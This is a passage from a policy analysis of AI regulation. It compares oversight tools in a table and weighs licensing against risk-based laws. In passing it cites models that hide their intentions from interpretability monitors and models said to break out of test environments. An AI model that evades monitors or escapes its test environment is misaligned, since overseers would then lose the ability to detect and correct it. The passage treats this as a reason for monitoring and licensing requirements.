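| Interpretability and monitoring | Only models whose developer uses the tools | Only if the law gives access to the results | Partly: the tools raise false alarms and miss things | Yes: they can work while the model runs | No: nobody has to act on an alert |
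| Chip verification | Partly: small, efficient runs escape it | Little: it shows computing, not ability | Yes, for compute figures | Yes: it can find a run before training ends | Yes, if the state can cut off chips |
| Liability and insurance | Yes: any model that causes harm | Late: mostly through court cases | Yes: both sides' experts examine the evidence | No: the harm comes first | Partly: damages stop at what the company owns |
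| Company boards | Yes: everything the company builds | No: they answer to shareholders | Partly: they rely on managers | Yes: they can meet at once | Yes, but profit may discourage them |
| Government institutes | Partly: mostly models that companies offer | Partly: companies choose what to share | Yes: they employ their own testers | Partly: most tests precede release | No: they lack enforcement powers |
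| Capability-linked buffers | Partly: they include internal models, but scores depend on compute | Yes: companies report in a standard form | Partly: the scores are estimates | Yes: duties tighten as scores rise | Only once a law makes them binding |

The technical tools do badly in the last column because they produce evidence without obliging anyone to use it. If an interpretability monitor flagged a model that was hiding its intentions, the company could then lawfully lower the monitor's sensitivity, if its own safety framework allowed that. A law could forbid this, but it would have to specify how much hidden misbehaviour a monitor must catch, and officials can't set that figure sensibly until researchers have measured what good monitors achieve.

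Licensing depends on the tools even more than disclosure does, because a licensing agency must approve or reject each application. It needs chip records to find developers that never applied, testers with deep access to examine those that did, and incident reports to learn which approvals were mistakes. Without these, the agency would have little basis for its decisions.

### Replacing risk-based law or adding to it

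Amodei says it is time to "go beyond transparency" and compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines (Quartz, 2026). Supporters of a new system argue that when an error could be irreversible, a company should have to prove its case before it acts. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs similarly complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

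Defenders of the present laws reply that disclosure must come first. They can cite Washington's unpublished framework as an example of what happens when officials control releases before anyone has settled the criteria.

Risk-based regulation and licensing can be combined. American law on medical devices sorts products by risk and licenses some of them. Elastic bandages need only meet general rules, while an implanted pacemaker normally needs approval before sale. A licensing law for AI would also have to define which models need a licence, so compute thresholds and capability tests would cause the same difficulties as under the laws it replaced. Smaller developers and ordinary products would still need some rules.

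Most of the American proposals accept this in practice. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor" that leaves states free to go further, and Anthropic wants state laws to stand unless Congress passes something at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against overly broad regulatory power, though it asks for the government to be able to block dangerous models.

It would be better to keep the risk-based laws and add a licence for the few most capable models, provided that somebody can already test the first licence conditions. An agency could require a developer to show that its test environment withstands attacks by its own best hacking model, that its monitors catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour, and that outside evaluators have the access they need. It could add conditions on biological weapons or automated research as the tests improve. Congress could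 also fund the testers before the licence takes effect, and the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would start are long enough to train some of them.
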